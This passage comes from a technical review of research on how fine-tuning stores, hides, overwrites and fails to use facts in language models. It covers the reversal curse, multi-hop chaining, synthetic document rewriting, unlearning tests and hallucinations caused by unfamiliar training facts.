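Tests run before any long sequence of later facts give stronger evidence that access can be a problem. The researchers taught the model pairs of facts by restating them in varied ways, then asked 47 questions that each required both facts in a pair. It answered 32% correctly, compared with 91% when both facts were in the prompt. When asked to state one of the facts, it gave the right content only 34% of the time, although it could usually answer questions about each fact separately. Putting the true statements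 in the trained model's prompt raised its accuracy on the paired questions to 63%. A model trained on one unrelated fact scored 66% with the same statements in its prompt, so part of the shortfall from 91% was again due to general damage.

### Facts that come back after retraining

Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning can hide what a model knows. Palit and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan that a different prompt can restore capabilities a language model seems to have lost. Zheng, Cai and colleagues then showed something similar for facts, in closely controlled experiments, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025).

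In one experiment, researchers trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in this training and retrained each on half of the old questions. They then tested it on the other half, so the retraining did not supply any of the tested answers. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the final model to 96%. These scores required the whole answer to match, a stricter standard than the 10% figure, which counted only the first token.

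This is much better evidence of a hidden fact than a retained log-probability, because the model gave the right answers again. Zheng and colleagues argue that the model had lost "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. The result may not carry over to the Baseten facts, because the model was pretrained on the biographies for 80,000 steps, while each Baseten fact was trained for at most a few hundred. A comparable test would be to retrain the model on ten of its twenty facts and ask it about the other ten.

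### Freezing the lower layers

Zheng and colleagues traced much of the loss to the early updates. The first 150 steps of training on new people changed the weights in nearly the same space of directions as the training that had taught the model to answer the old questions, and seemed to undo that training. Later steps changed the weights in different directions, especially in the lower layers, which process the text first. The researchers therefore froze the lower layers and the vectors that represent the input tokens while the model learned about the new people.

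Without freezing, the model ended with 11% accuracy on the old questions. With seven layers frozen, and training stopped once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%, it kept 44%. No other tested method that worked without stored old data kept more than 23% while learning the new facts equally well. Replay did considerably better, keeping 77% when 20% of the old questions were mixed in and 81% when 50% were.

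Freezing also limits what a model can learn. When Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 3 ten successive batches of new facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised final accuracy across the batches from 62.5% to 70.9%. Freezing three lowered it to 56.3%, and freezing six from the start lowered it to 51.5%. The method is better suited to a model that already has the knowledge and needs to keep its way of answering than to one that must keep learning new facts. Even in the biography experiment, the model still got more than half of the old questions wrong.

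### Facts that direct edits cover up

Direct editing can also help check whether a new answer destroys an old one. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied edits made with ROME and MEMIT, such as changing the element that Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They looked for a mask, a fixed set of positions in the edited weight matrix that would bring back the original answer when set to zero. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits, then applied it to edits of other facts.

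In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the mask removed 4.5–15.3% of the weights in the edited layer and made the original answer more probable than the new one for 68–82% of the unseen edits. By a stricter measure, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60–78% of cases. The mask was the same for every fact, so it could not have supplied the individual answers, which must have survived elsewhere in the model.

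Holmov and colleagues found that an edit adds an unusually strong signal at the edited layer. Attention in later layers picks up this signal, which outweighs the old answer, while most later feed-forward processing continues much as before. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits depended heavily on the masked positions.

The experiment covers two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, and facts that the models had learned in pretraining. ROME changes a single matrix and MEMIT changes a few, so the rest of the network stays the same, including any other places where pretraining stored the same fact. Long fine-tuning can change far more of the model, so the survival of old facts after an edit is weak evidence that they survive a long sequence of training.

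### When a fact counts as erased

To decide whether a fact is gone, we need something to compare the model with. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) concerns unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Its standard is a model retrained without that data. For Zorvathine, the comparison would be a model given the same sequence of training with that one fact left out.

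The fact is erased if no test that withholds the answer can distinguish the two models in what they know about Zorvathine. Such tests include:

- asking in other ways, with worked examples or different wording;
- comparing the probability of the right answer with that of equally plausible wrong ones;
- retraining on other old facts, as Zheng and colleagues did;
- changing the weights without using the answer, as Palit and colleagues did by removing the largest piece of each update;
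- teaching the fact again and counting how many steps it takes.

Recovering the answer even once shows that the fact was hidden rather than erased. Erasure is harder to show because a fact that one method fails to recover may still be recoverable by another, so the evidence for it grows gradually as different methods fail.

Accuracy before any attempt at recovery is a poor guide to whether a model can recover. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that models' scores could collapse equally badly whether or not the loss was reversible, and that the difference became clear only when the researchers retrained the models. A better early sign was how far the hidden states had moved. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the hidden states moved a long way and the models recovered poorly, while at 0.000005 or below, the states moved less and the models recovered well.

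Luo and colleagues observed something close to real erasure. They trained a small transformer on English and French, then continued on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but if French returned to the training data before about step 100, it recovered the language immediately. After that, relearning was much slower, and a relevant French passage in the prompt hardly helped the model predict more French. The experiment concerned a whole language rather than a single fact.

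The Baseten researchers also tested relearning. One forgotten fact took all the training steps allowed and showed no benefit from its earlier training, while a fact the model had never seen took eight steps. The researchers argue that relearning was slow because the model first had to displace newer facts that it now gave in answer to questions about the old one, though slow relearning would ordinarily be evidence against a surviving trace of the fact. The experiment included too few forgotten facts to distinguish between these explanations. The retained log-probability shows that training left a lasting change in the weights, but it remains unclear whether that change still contains the answer about Zorvathine.

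## Why a model can recite a fact and fail to use it

A model can fail to use a fact even when no later training has interfered with it. Right after fine-tuning, it may recite that Ilse Torvane comes from Tromsø, yet fail to name an engineer from Tromsø. Three papers from September 2023 documented such failures, and researchers have since studied the network's internals to find the cause.

### The reversal curse

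Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name came before the description in one set of 30 facts and after it in another set of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. A third set gave each fact in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed.

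Where training had put the description first, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, named the right person 96.7% of the time. When the researchers gave it those people's names and asked for the descriptions, it got 0.1% right. For the facts with the name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time but never produced the right name from a description. (The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

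The model showed no sign of partial learning either. When given a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

The next-word loss may explain this, because it only trains the model to predict later words from earlier ones. When a sentence gives Barrington's name before the description, training corrects the model's prediction of the description from the name, but not of the name from the description. In terms of the associative memory W, the update stores the description under the name's key. Using the description as a key returns nothing useful, even though W holds both halves of the pair.

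*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this account. It reports that GLM, which was pretrained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in other ways, but a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead changed the data. They trained models on each text forwards and backwards, so that every description also came before its name, and kept names intact in the backward copy. These models did far better on reversals than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

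GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. For the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had answered correctly, they then gave it the parent and asked for the child. It named the celebrity in only 33% of cases. This test is less conclusive than the one with invented people, because the researchers could not check which order GPT-4's training data used. Models reverse such facts easily when the original sentence is in the prompt.

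### Facts attached to the wrong words

A model can also fail when the question runs in the same direction as the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, in that order. After 540 passes through the data, a model with 124 million weights predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time.

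The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half. It answered 9.7% of these correctly. A model with 682 million weights, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed. Changing the biographies solved the problem.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about people not in the question training |
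|---|---|
| One, always in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. Before the model predicts a person's employer, it has already read their birth date, city, university and field of study. Together these details identify the person as well as the name does, so the loss is equally low whether the model relies on them or on the name. If the model learned to rely on those details, a question that contains only the name lacks the clues it needs. When the order varies, the name is the only clue that always comes first. In the standard order, the birth date came directly after the name, and the model trained on one biography per person answered 33%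 of birth date questions correctly, much more than for the other details.

Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by training simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time at earlier points, but nearly 100% of the time at the word just before the employer. When the model had trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, classifiers could read almost every detail before any of the six had appeared.

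Two other changes helped without rewording the test subjects' biographies. When the pretraining data included everyone's biography and questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Each question starts from a name, so training on questions teaches the model to link facts to names from the start. Adding varied biographies for only some of the people also improved accuracy on the rest. Web text about well-documented people may therefore help a model recall facts about obscure ones.

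### Facts the model can state but not work with

A model that links a fact to the right name can recall the fact but may still be unable to work out anything from it. In a companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could state people's details almost perfectly and fine-tuned them to answer questions about those details, such as whether Anya Forger was born in an even month. The training included 25,000 examples, far more than the models needed to sort twelve months into two groups. They still failed on people outside the examples, even though they could state those people's birth months.

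Comparisons were just as hard. After 2.5 million training examples, models were barely better than guessing at which of two people had the higher-ranked attribute out of 100 possibilities. Some models could give a full birth date but not the year alone, because they had learned to produce the year after the month and day.

The models succeeded when they wrote down the fact before using it, a method called chain of thought. After writing "October", a model could write that October is the tenth month and therefore even. Training with written steps did not improve its answers when it had to reply immediately. The problem was specific to facts in the weights, since GPT-4 could determine whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing out the sum.

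GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed simple questions of this kind in May 2024. More recent models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Doing so helped GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro in tests by Calderon and colleagues, which included some reversed questions.

### Two lookups in one pass

If writing down the intermediate fact helps, the model must have it in its weights. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) looked for where the model fails to use that fact. They took obscure facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the six models they tested could answer no more than 6% of questions about these facts. The researchers fine-tuned the models on questions that each required one fact, then tested them on two ways of combining facts.

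A chaining question requires the model to use one fact to find another. For example, the model learned in training that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to name the drug that targets a protein expressed in embryos. An intersection question is about what two subjects have in common. In one case, the model learned that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries the drug propiolactone, and it also learned distracting facts, such as a side effect of acitretin. It then had to name the protein that carries both drugs.

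After 50 passes through 1,000 biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of them. It correctly answered 77.4% of the intersection questions but only 12.4% of the chaining questions. Intersection questions are easier because their answers are the same as in the training questions. Chaining accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% across models with 1 to 8 billion weights and sets of 100 to 10,000 facts.

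The order of a transformer's layers suggests why chaining facts is hard. Each layer works on the output of the one below, and information about a word can't move back to an earlier layer. To answer immediately, the model has to get from "embryo" to IGFBP3 early enough for the remaining layers to get from IGFBP3 to mecasermin. If it only reaches IGFBP3 near the top, it can state IGFBP3, but the layers that could have used it to reach mecasermin have already run.

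#### Copying hidden states between layers

Dai and colleagues tested this idea with self-patching, which copies hidden states from one layer of a model to another. They ran the model on the chaining question and saved the hidden states of the word "embryo" at one layer, the source. They then reran the question, replaced that word's hidden states at another layer, the target, with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changed from wrong to right, the source layer held something useful that the target layer normally lacks.

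Repeating this for every pair of layers produces a square map. On its diagonal, the source and target are the same layer, so the copy changes nothing and the result is the model's unaided performance. The researchers made these maps throughout training, in runs that taught the model only the facts for a single question.

Before the model had learned the two facts, copying rarely helped. Around the time it could first recall them, copying began to produce the right answer in regions of the map away from the diagonal. These regions grew as training continued. The model became able to answer unaided in the runs where they reached the diagonal, but not in the others.

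The timing fits the idea that the model stores a fact before it can use it. In 43 Qwen runs, the model eventually learned to chain the facts. When recall began, some pair of layers already put the right answer first in 63% of those runs, while the unaided model answered correctly in 5%. In 26 Llama runs, the figures were 73% and 12%.

Copying worked best from late or early layers into the middle ones, and copying into the last layers did not help. The success of the late-to-middle copies fits the explanation that the fact becomes available too late. The early-to-middle copies are harder to explain, since the ordinary computation already passes from the early layers to the middle ones. Perhaps the layers in between overwrite something useful. Dai and colleagues conclude more generally that the fact is in the network but not where the model's reasoning takes place.

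#### Why learning stops after recall

The training loss contains only single-fact questions. For each one, the gradient with respect to the right answer's score is

∂L/∂z = p − 1

where z is the score and p is the probability the model gives that answer. At p = 0.5 the gradient is −0.5, but at p = 0.999 it is only −0.001. Dai and colleagues argue that once recall is nearly perfect, the gradient is too small to keep moving the fact into the layers where reasoning could use it.

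This argument needs a qualification because the training used AdamW, whose steps can stay sizeable when gradients are small. The stronger argument is that no term in the loss rewards the model for chaining facts, so the remaining gradient need not point in a direction that helps it do so. The model learns to chain facts only if that happens to come with better recall.

A right answer can also rank first well before its probability nears 1. This may explain why some models learn to chain facts a little later than to recall them. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained with LoRA on the facts for one question at a time, it recalled them all after 10.9 passes on average. In the runs where it learned to chain them reliably, it did so after 16.9 passes, but by the end of training it could answer only about a third of the chaining questions.

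#### How much of the gain is real

The best copies raised Qwen-2.5-7B's chaining accuracy from 12.4% to 50.4%. But Dai and colleagues tried every pair of layers and counted a question as correct if any pair gave the right answer. The model has 28 layers, so each question had 784 chances, and choosing the pair that worked required knowing the answer.

They partly measured this advantage by inserting hidden states from an unrelated question. They also asked the unaltered model to reason in two written steps.

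| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical facts | Chaining | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Two written reasoning steps | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| Best copy from an unrelated question | 19.4% | 89.0% |
| Best copy from the same question | 50.4% | 95.6% |

For chaining, unrelated states account for 7 of the 38 points gained. The gain could be inflated by more than that, because the unrelated states were always inserted into the layer they came from, which gave each question 28 chances instead of 784. For intersection, unrelated states produced nearly two-thirds of the gain, so that result is weak evidence of where the facts are.

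Other tests give better evidence that the copied state carries the fact. Among Qwen-2.5-7B runs that recalled both facts but never chained them, copying at the name in the question succeeded 64% of the time, versus 14% at a random position. Copying also worked when the hidden state came from the single-fact training question instead of the chaining question, with mostly the same pairs of layers (correlation 0.80). The 50.4% is best read as an upper limit for this kind of intervention, and Dai and colleagues describe it similarly.

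Written reasoning brought the score on chaining questions to 39.0% without any knowledge of the answer. Once the model has written "IGFBP3", the name passes through every layer again as part of the text, so the second lookup can start from the first layer. Scores on intersection questions may have dropped partly because the scoring rejected any reply without the label "Answer:".

#### Training the middle layers to hold the fact

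Dai and colleagues then built the copying into training. Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = −log p + λ · ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

h_mid is the hidden state of the subject's name halfway up the network, h_late is its state three-quarters of the way up, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method treats h_late as fixed, so training moves the middle state towards the late state. The penalty doesn't disappear when recall becomes perfect. The finished model needs no copying.

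With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The gains in two Llama models were smaller, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. Recall stayed at about 98% or higher. The researchers chose the pair of layers by its score on Qwen-2.5-3B's test questions, which slightly favours that model, but the method also improved the other three models in every run.

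The improvement supports the idea that the fact's position matters. For instance, applying the penalty to the words just before the name had no effect. However, pulling a middle layer towards an earlier one also raised Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy, to 15.9%, so late layers are not the only useful source. Even after the remedy, every model failed on more than four-fifths of the chaining questions.

### How the training examples affect recall and use

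Dai and colleagues used one format for all their training data. Other researchers have varied the format and found that a model can use facts stored in its weights when the training examples give it the right kind of practice.

Fine-tuning is said to teach style well and facts badly. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) found this contrast with Gemini 1.5 Pro in *From Style to Facts*. They trained versions of the model to write in ten different tones, such as sarcastic or formal, and another model matched 96.3% of the replies to the right tone. After training on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, the model answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

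They argue that learning a tone and learning facts differ in several ordinary ways, not in kind. A tone amounts to a few bits of information, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone training also used conversations like those in its test, while the fact training used articles and its test used questions.

Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts, using about 10,000 characters of text for each fact whatever the format. Training on questions and answers usually worked best. It beat training on Wikipedia-style articles even when the test was to fill a gap in such an article. Numerical facts were harder to learn than others, and accuracy fell as the number of facts grew. It made little difference whether a fact concerned the real world, an invented subject or a persona the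 model was supposed to play, although the persona facts came only in a role-play format.

These results count against a sharp distinction between teaching facts and teaching tasks, but they don't eliminate the distinction between recalling a fact and using it. Both Gemini models did poorly on questions that required a trained fact as one step in their reasoning, even after training on examples of such reasoning. The researchers had kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts when the fact was in its prompt.

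#### Whether the answer is already in the input

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, compared training tasks that presented the same 126 facts about events in 2024. Models learned to answer questions about the facts, fill in missing words, translate the facts from French into English, or convert them into JSON, a structured data format. On reworded questions, the researchers report average accuracy of 48% after question training, 32% after filling in blanks, 20% after JSON conversion and 17% after translation, though their main table gives an average of 53% for question training. Most models scored 5–10% before this training.

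Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to how deeply each task makes a model process the text. The training loss may be a simpler explanation. In translation and JSON conversion, the input contains the whole fact, so the model can produce the right output by copying, with little need to store the fact. When a question or a blank leaves out the key information, the model can reduce the loss only by getting that information from its weights. The models trained on questions also had an advantage because the test used the same format.

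After question training, accuracy on the reworded questions rose with model size, from 38% for the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 to 72% for the 72-billion-weight version. But on human-written questions that required applying a fact in a broader context, the five models in the main comparison averaged only 24%, less than half their accuracy on the direct questions.

#### Rote learning that does generalise

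Learning a fact in a single form doesn't always make it hard to recall in another, though Allen-Zhu and Li's results might suggest it does. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 100 pairs of invented names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. A meaningless token joined the names in each pair, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes, they trained the model once on an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for 50 of the pairs.

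The model then answered 76% of questions correctly across the five relations, in wordings it had not seen. For pairs left out of the question training, the probability of the right answer to the trained question rose from 0.18 to 0.79. With author facts, training on a question about just one pair, repeated eight times, was enough for 76% accuracy with new wordings. More rote learning at the start also helped. In the same test with 50 pairs, models that had only partly memorised the pairs after three passes reached 35%, compared with 98% after 20 passes.

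Two differences help explain why this succeeded when a single biography failed. In Wu and colleagues' texts, the answer comes almost directly after the name, so the model has no other details to rely on. Attaching the fact to the name seems to matter more than presenting it in many forms. Their model had also been through ordinary pretraining, so it could already recall facts about people, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to learn to do this from the biographies.

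The success was mostly in recall. After training on reversed questions for some of the mothers and children, the model correctly answered 26% of reversed questions about this relation, up from zero. In a chaining test, it had to combine a mother's name with the place where her child had studied. Twenty passes of rote learning raised accuracy on this test from 14% to 36%, but 15 passes brought no improvement. With the facts in the prompt, the same model scored at least 95% on both kinds of question.

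### Rewriting the source text at scale

These results suggest rewriting a document before training on it, so that its facts appear in many orders, formats and combinations. The Baseten researchers did this with single sentences, and training on the varied restatements also did less damage to facts learned earlier. Other groups have rewritten whole collections of documents into hundreds of times the original amount of text.

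#### Writing about pairs of subjects

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, a language model first lists the people, places, ideas and other subjects in a document. It then writes a new text, based on the document, about how each pair or group of three relates. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens this way, or about 350 for each token in the originals.

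The researchers continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the new text, mixed with some general text. They asked it 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions without giving it the documents. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. The original model reached 60.4% when a retrieval system supplied it with passages, so training achieved 80% of retrieval's gain. Combining the two gave 62.6%.

Training on the original documents made the model worse than it was before. As the amount of training text grew, accuracy improved more slowly with simple paraphrases than with EntiGraph's text, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases. With EntiGraph's text, accuracy kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens.

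The new text contains no facts that can't be worked out from the originals. Yang, Band and colleagues explain its value with a model of a network of subjects. If a document links A to B in one place and B to C in another, a model that simply memorises these links won't know how A relates to C. When EntiGraph writes about A and C, it states that link, and the model can memorise it too. After t new texts, the share of all links that the model knows is approximately

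A(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share stated in the originals and C is the further share that the new texts can eventually add. The links fall into groups. Group k has size μ(k), and aₖ is the chance that a new text covers a given link in it. The model learns links faster when more texts cover them, and it never learns links that no chain of facts in the documents supports. A curve of this form closely fitted the measured accuracy.

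If this explanation is right, GPT-4 chains the facts in advance while rewriting, and the smaller model memorises the results without learning to chain facts itself. Rewriting would then help with conclusions that the rewritten text covers, but not with a question that needs a combination nobody wrote down.

It also makes the comparison with retrieval less equal than it looks, because the trained model had the benefit of GPT-4's analysis while the retrieval system had to interpret the original passages itself. The search returned text from the right article 99.6% of the time, and GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the right document in its prompt, so most of the retrieval system's errors probably came from Llama's limited ability to read long passages.

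#### Letting the model choose how to study

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to rewrite each document. It might propose a timeline for a historical article, or analogies, quizzes or links to related subjects for another text. It then applies each strategy to the document separately. In another version, the researchers tell the model what kind of test is ahead and have it generate possible questions before choosing its strategies.

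Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words from the Wikipedia pages behind a set of 3,449 obscure questions. These pages make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million articles, so each page led to about 670,000 new words on average. They don't give the length of the pages, but at 1,000 to 2,000 words each, the method would have produced 330 to 670 new words per original word, a ratio similar to EntiGraph's or somewhat higher. They also applied the method to company filings in FinanceBench, a set of questions about finance. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

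| Training, or documents in the prompt | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
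| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| Right documents in the prompt, no training | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the model trained with Active Reading matched the untrained model with the right documents in its prompt. The untrained model was a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and it seems to have been poor at using documents in its prompt. A 70-billion-weight Llama that had been trained to follow instructions reached 90.6% with the same documents. The Active Reading model was further behind on finance, especially when the questions included calculations and reasoning.

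The 8-billion-weight model scored higher after training on text it had generated itself (66.3%) than after training on text from the 70-billion-weight model (62.3%). This makes it less likely that such methods work only by passing on a larger model's knowledge. Active Reading also taught the model more than the generated questions and answers did, even though its text covered slightly fewer of the answers. Lin and colleagues credit the variety of its text, which repeated the same phrases less often than text from the other methods.

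#### What happens with more documents

Accuracy on the original questions fell substantially when Lin and colleagues applied the method to 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia pages. The model still gave plausible answers, but they were often wrong in detail. When asked who received a certain award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more general pretraining text restored accuracy, though the researchers do not know why the general text helped.

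They then generated 1 trillion tokens from all 6 million articles, about 167,000 per article, and trained the same Llama model on 8 trillion tokens in total, half of them general text. Accuracy on SimpleQA, the full set of obscure questions, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. That is close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, but far below the 66% the method reached on the smaller collection. Accuracy fell on other tasks, from 54.4% to 48.6% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 48.0% to 39.4% on a programming test.

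## What happens when a new fact is unfamiliar or replaces an old one

The effect of training on a fact also depends on what the model knew beforehand. If the fact is about something unfamiliar, learning it can make the model wrong about other things. If it contradicts an answer the model already gives, the old answer may remain alongside the new one.

### Learning facts the model did not know

In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues published an experiment on unfamiliar facts, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four groups. A fact is highly known if the model's most likely answer is always right, maybe known if that answer is only sometimes right, and weakly known if it is never right but a randomly sampled answer sometimes is. If the model never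 gives the right answer, the fact is unknown.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned the unknown facts, its false answers to other questions increased roughly linearly.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated this experiment with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5. They trained it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in, and tested it on other highly known facts. In the first pass or two through the training data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. A model trained only on the known facts finished at 96%, so the unknown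 facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, finished at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

Accuracy fell more on maybe-known facts, which the model knew less firmly, from about 64% to 43%. Training on the mixture barely changed accuracy on weakly known facts, but training only on highly known facts lowered it from about 16% to 4–5%. Training on easy facts may have made the model worse at recalling obscure ones.

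Confident errors can also arise without fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues found that their small models became overconfident about people outside the training data when they left the plateau and began to learn individual facts.

### Why the old answers go wrong

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations: training on unknown facts might teach a model to guess, new facts might use up its capacity, or new facts might interfere with similar ones. They extended their invented-places experiment to a million new facts. Learning places with town-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while learning places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. The model learned every new fact in both cases.

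This result is good evidence against a shortage of capacity, which should have caused similar losses with both kinds of name. It is weaker evidence against guessing, because the model could have learned to guess only when a name looked like a town. However, the hidden states of known places also moved about twice as far when the new names were town-like, which supports interference.

The researchers derived a rough formula for the chance of forgetting an old fact h:

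P(forget h) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))), where S = Σⱼ (kⱼ · kₕ)²

Here m is the margin by which the right answer's score led the next best one before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate, and d is the number of dimensions. S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and the new facts' keys, and g is a decreasing function. Quadrupling the number of new facts while keeping the same average squared overlap would double √S, which has the same effect as halving the margin. Maybe-known facts presumably start with smaller margins, which would explain their larger losses.

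The derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, so it leaves out the common shift that Palit and colleagues studied. In the experiments, however, the answers were countries, and the same countries appeared many times. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which facts are more at risk, not how many the model will forget.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose a different cause. They taught the same Qwen model four details about each of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them. In one version, all the questions about one detail, such as the field of study, concerned unfamiliar people instead. Accuracy on that detail fell by more than half for known people who were not in the fine-tuning data. The model's attention layers also gave less weight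 to the person's name when it answered.

A few unfamiliar examples did much more damage when the training data had no familiar examples of the same detail. The damage also spread mainly to questions with similar wording. In an experiment with reasoning questions, accuracy fell by 17–19 points on questions that shared most of their words with the training questions and by 6–7 points on questions with different wording, whether or not the meaning matched.

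The evidence linking attention to errors is mostly correlational. When Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the attention layers' output, the model kept more of its old answers, but on some tests its attention to names fell further than it had without the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model. A model can therefore forget even when its attention weights don't change, although changes to other weights can still alter what the model attends to.

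Much of the loss in Dang and colleagues' experiment seems to have been reversible. When they saved the familiar people for the last 20% of training, the model's accuracy approached that of a model trained only on familiar people. Training on the same data in random order worked less well. Accuracy also recovered on details that were absent from the final stretch, so the model must still have had them in its weights, as in Zheng and colleagues' retraining experiment.

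### Learning new facts while keeping the old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the loss. The table shows the 1.5-billion-weight model's final accuracy on the unknown facts it trained on and on the known facts kept out of training.

| Training method | Unknown facts | Known facts kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
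| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, matrices of width 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Penalty for changing weights important to known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This could suit a developer who wants to teach a format or a style. According to the paper's appendix, protecting old facts requires training only a single attention matrix, not all the attention weights. This contradicts the figures in the table.

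Self-distillation was the only method that did well on both measures. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts, to teach it the format, and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. They then trained the student on the full mixture with the loss

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student)

L_task is the ordinary next-token loss. The KL term measures how far the student's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The full version also rescales both sets of probabilities. The penalty applies only to texts in the training batch, but it also protected facts outside the batch.

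To find out which probabilities mattered, the researchers applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position. In the experiment with 10,000 invented places, the loss of old facts was about 3 points with the teacher's 76 most likely tokens and about 10 points with 76 random tokens, the same as with no penalty. The penalty therefore had to protect the model's ranking of plausible answers. Penalizing the distance the weights moved helped only when the penalty was strong enough to keep the model from learning the new facts.

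The problem was smaller with realistic data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies, the model's accuracy on known facts was 2.6 percentage points below where it started and 7.4 points below the highest value in any of the runs. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points higher than it started. The test had 229 questions, so 2.6 points is about six answers.

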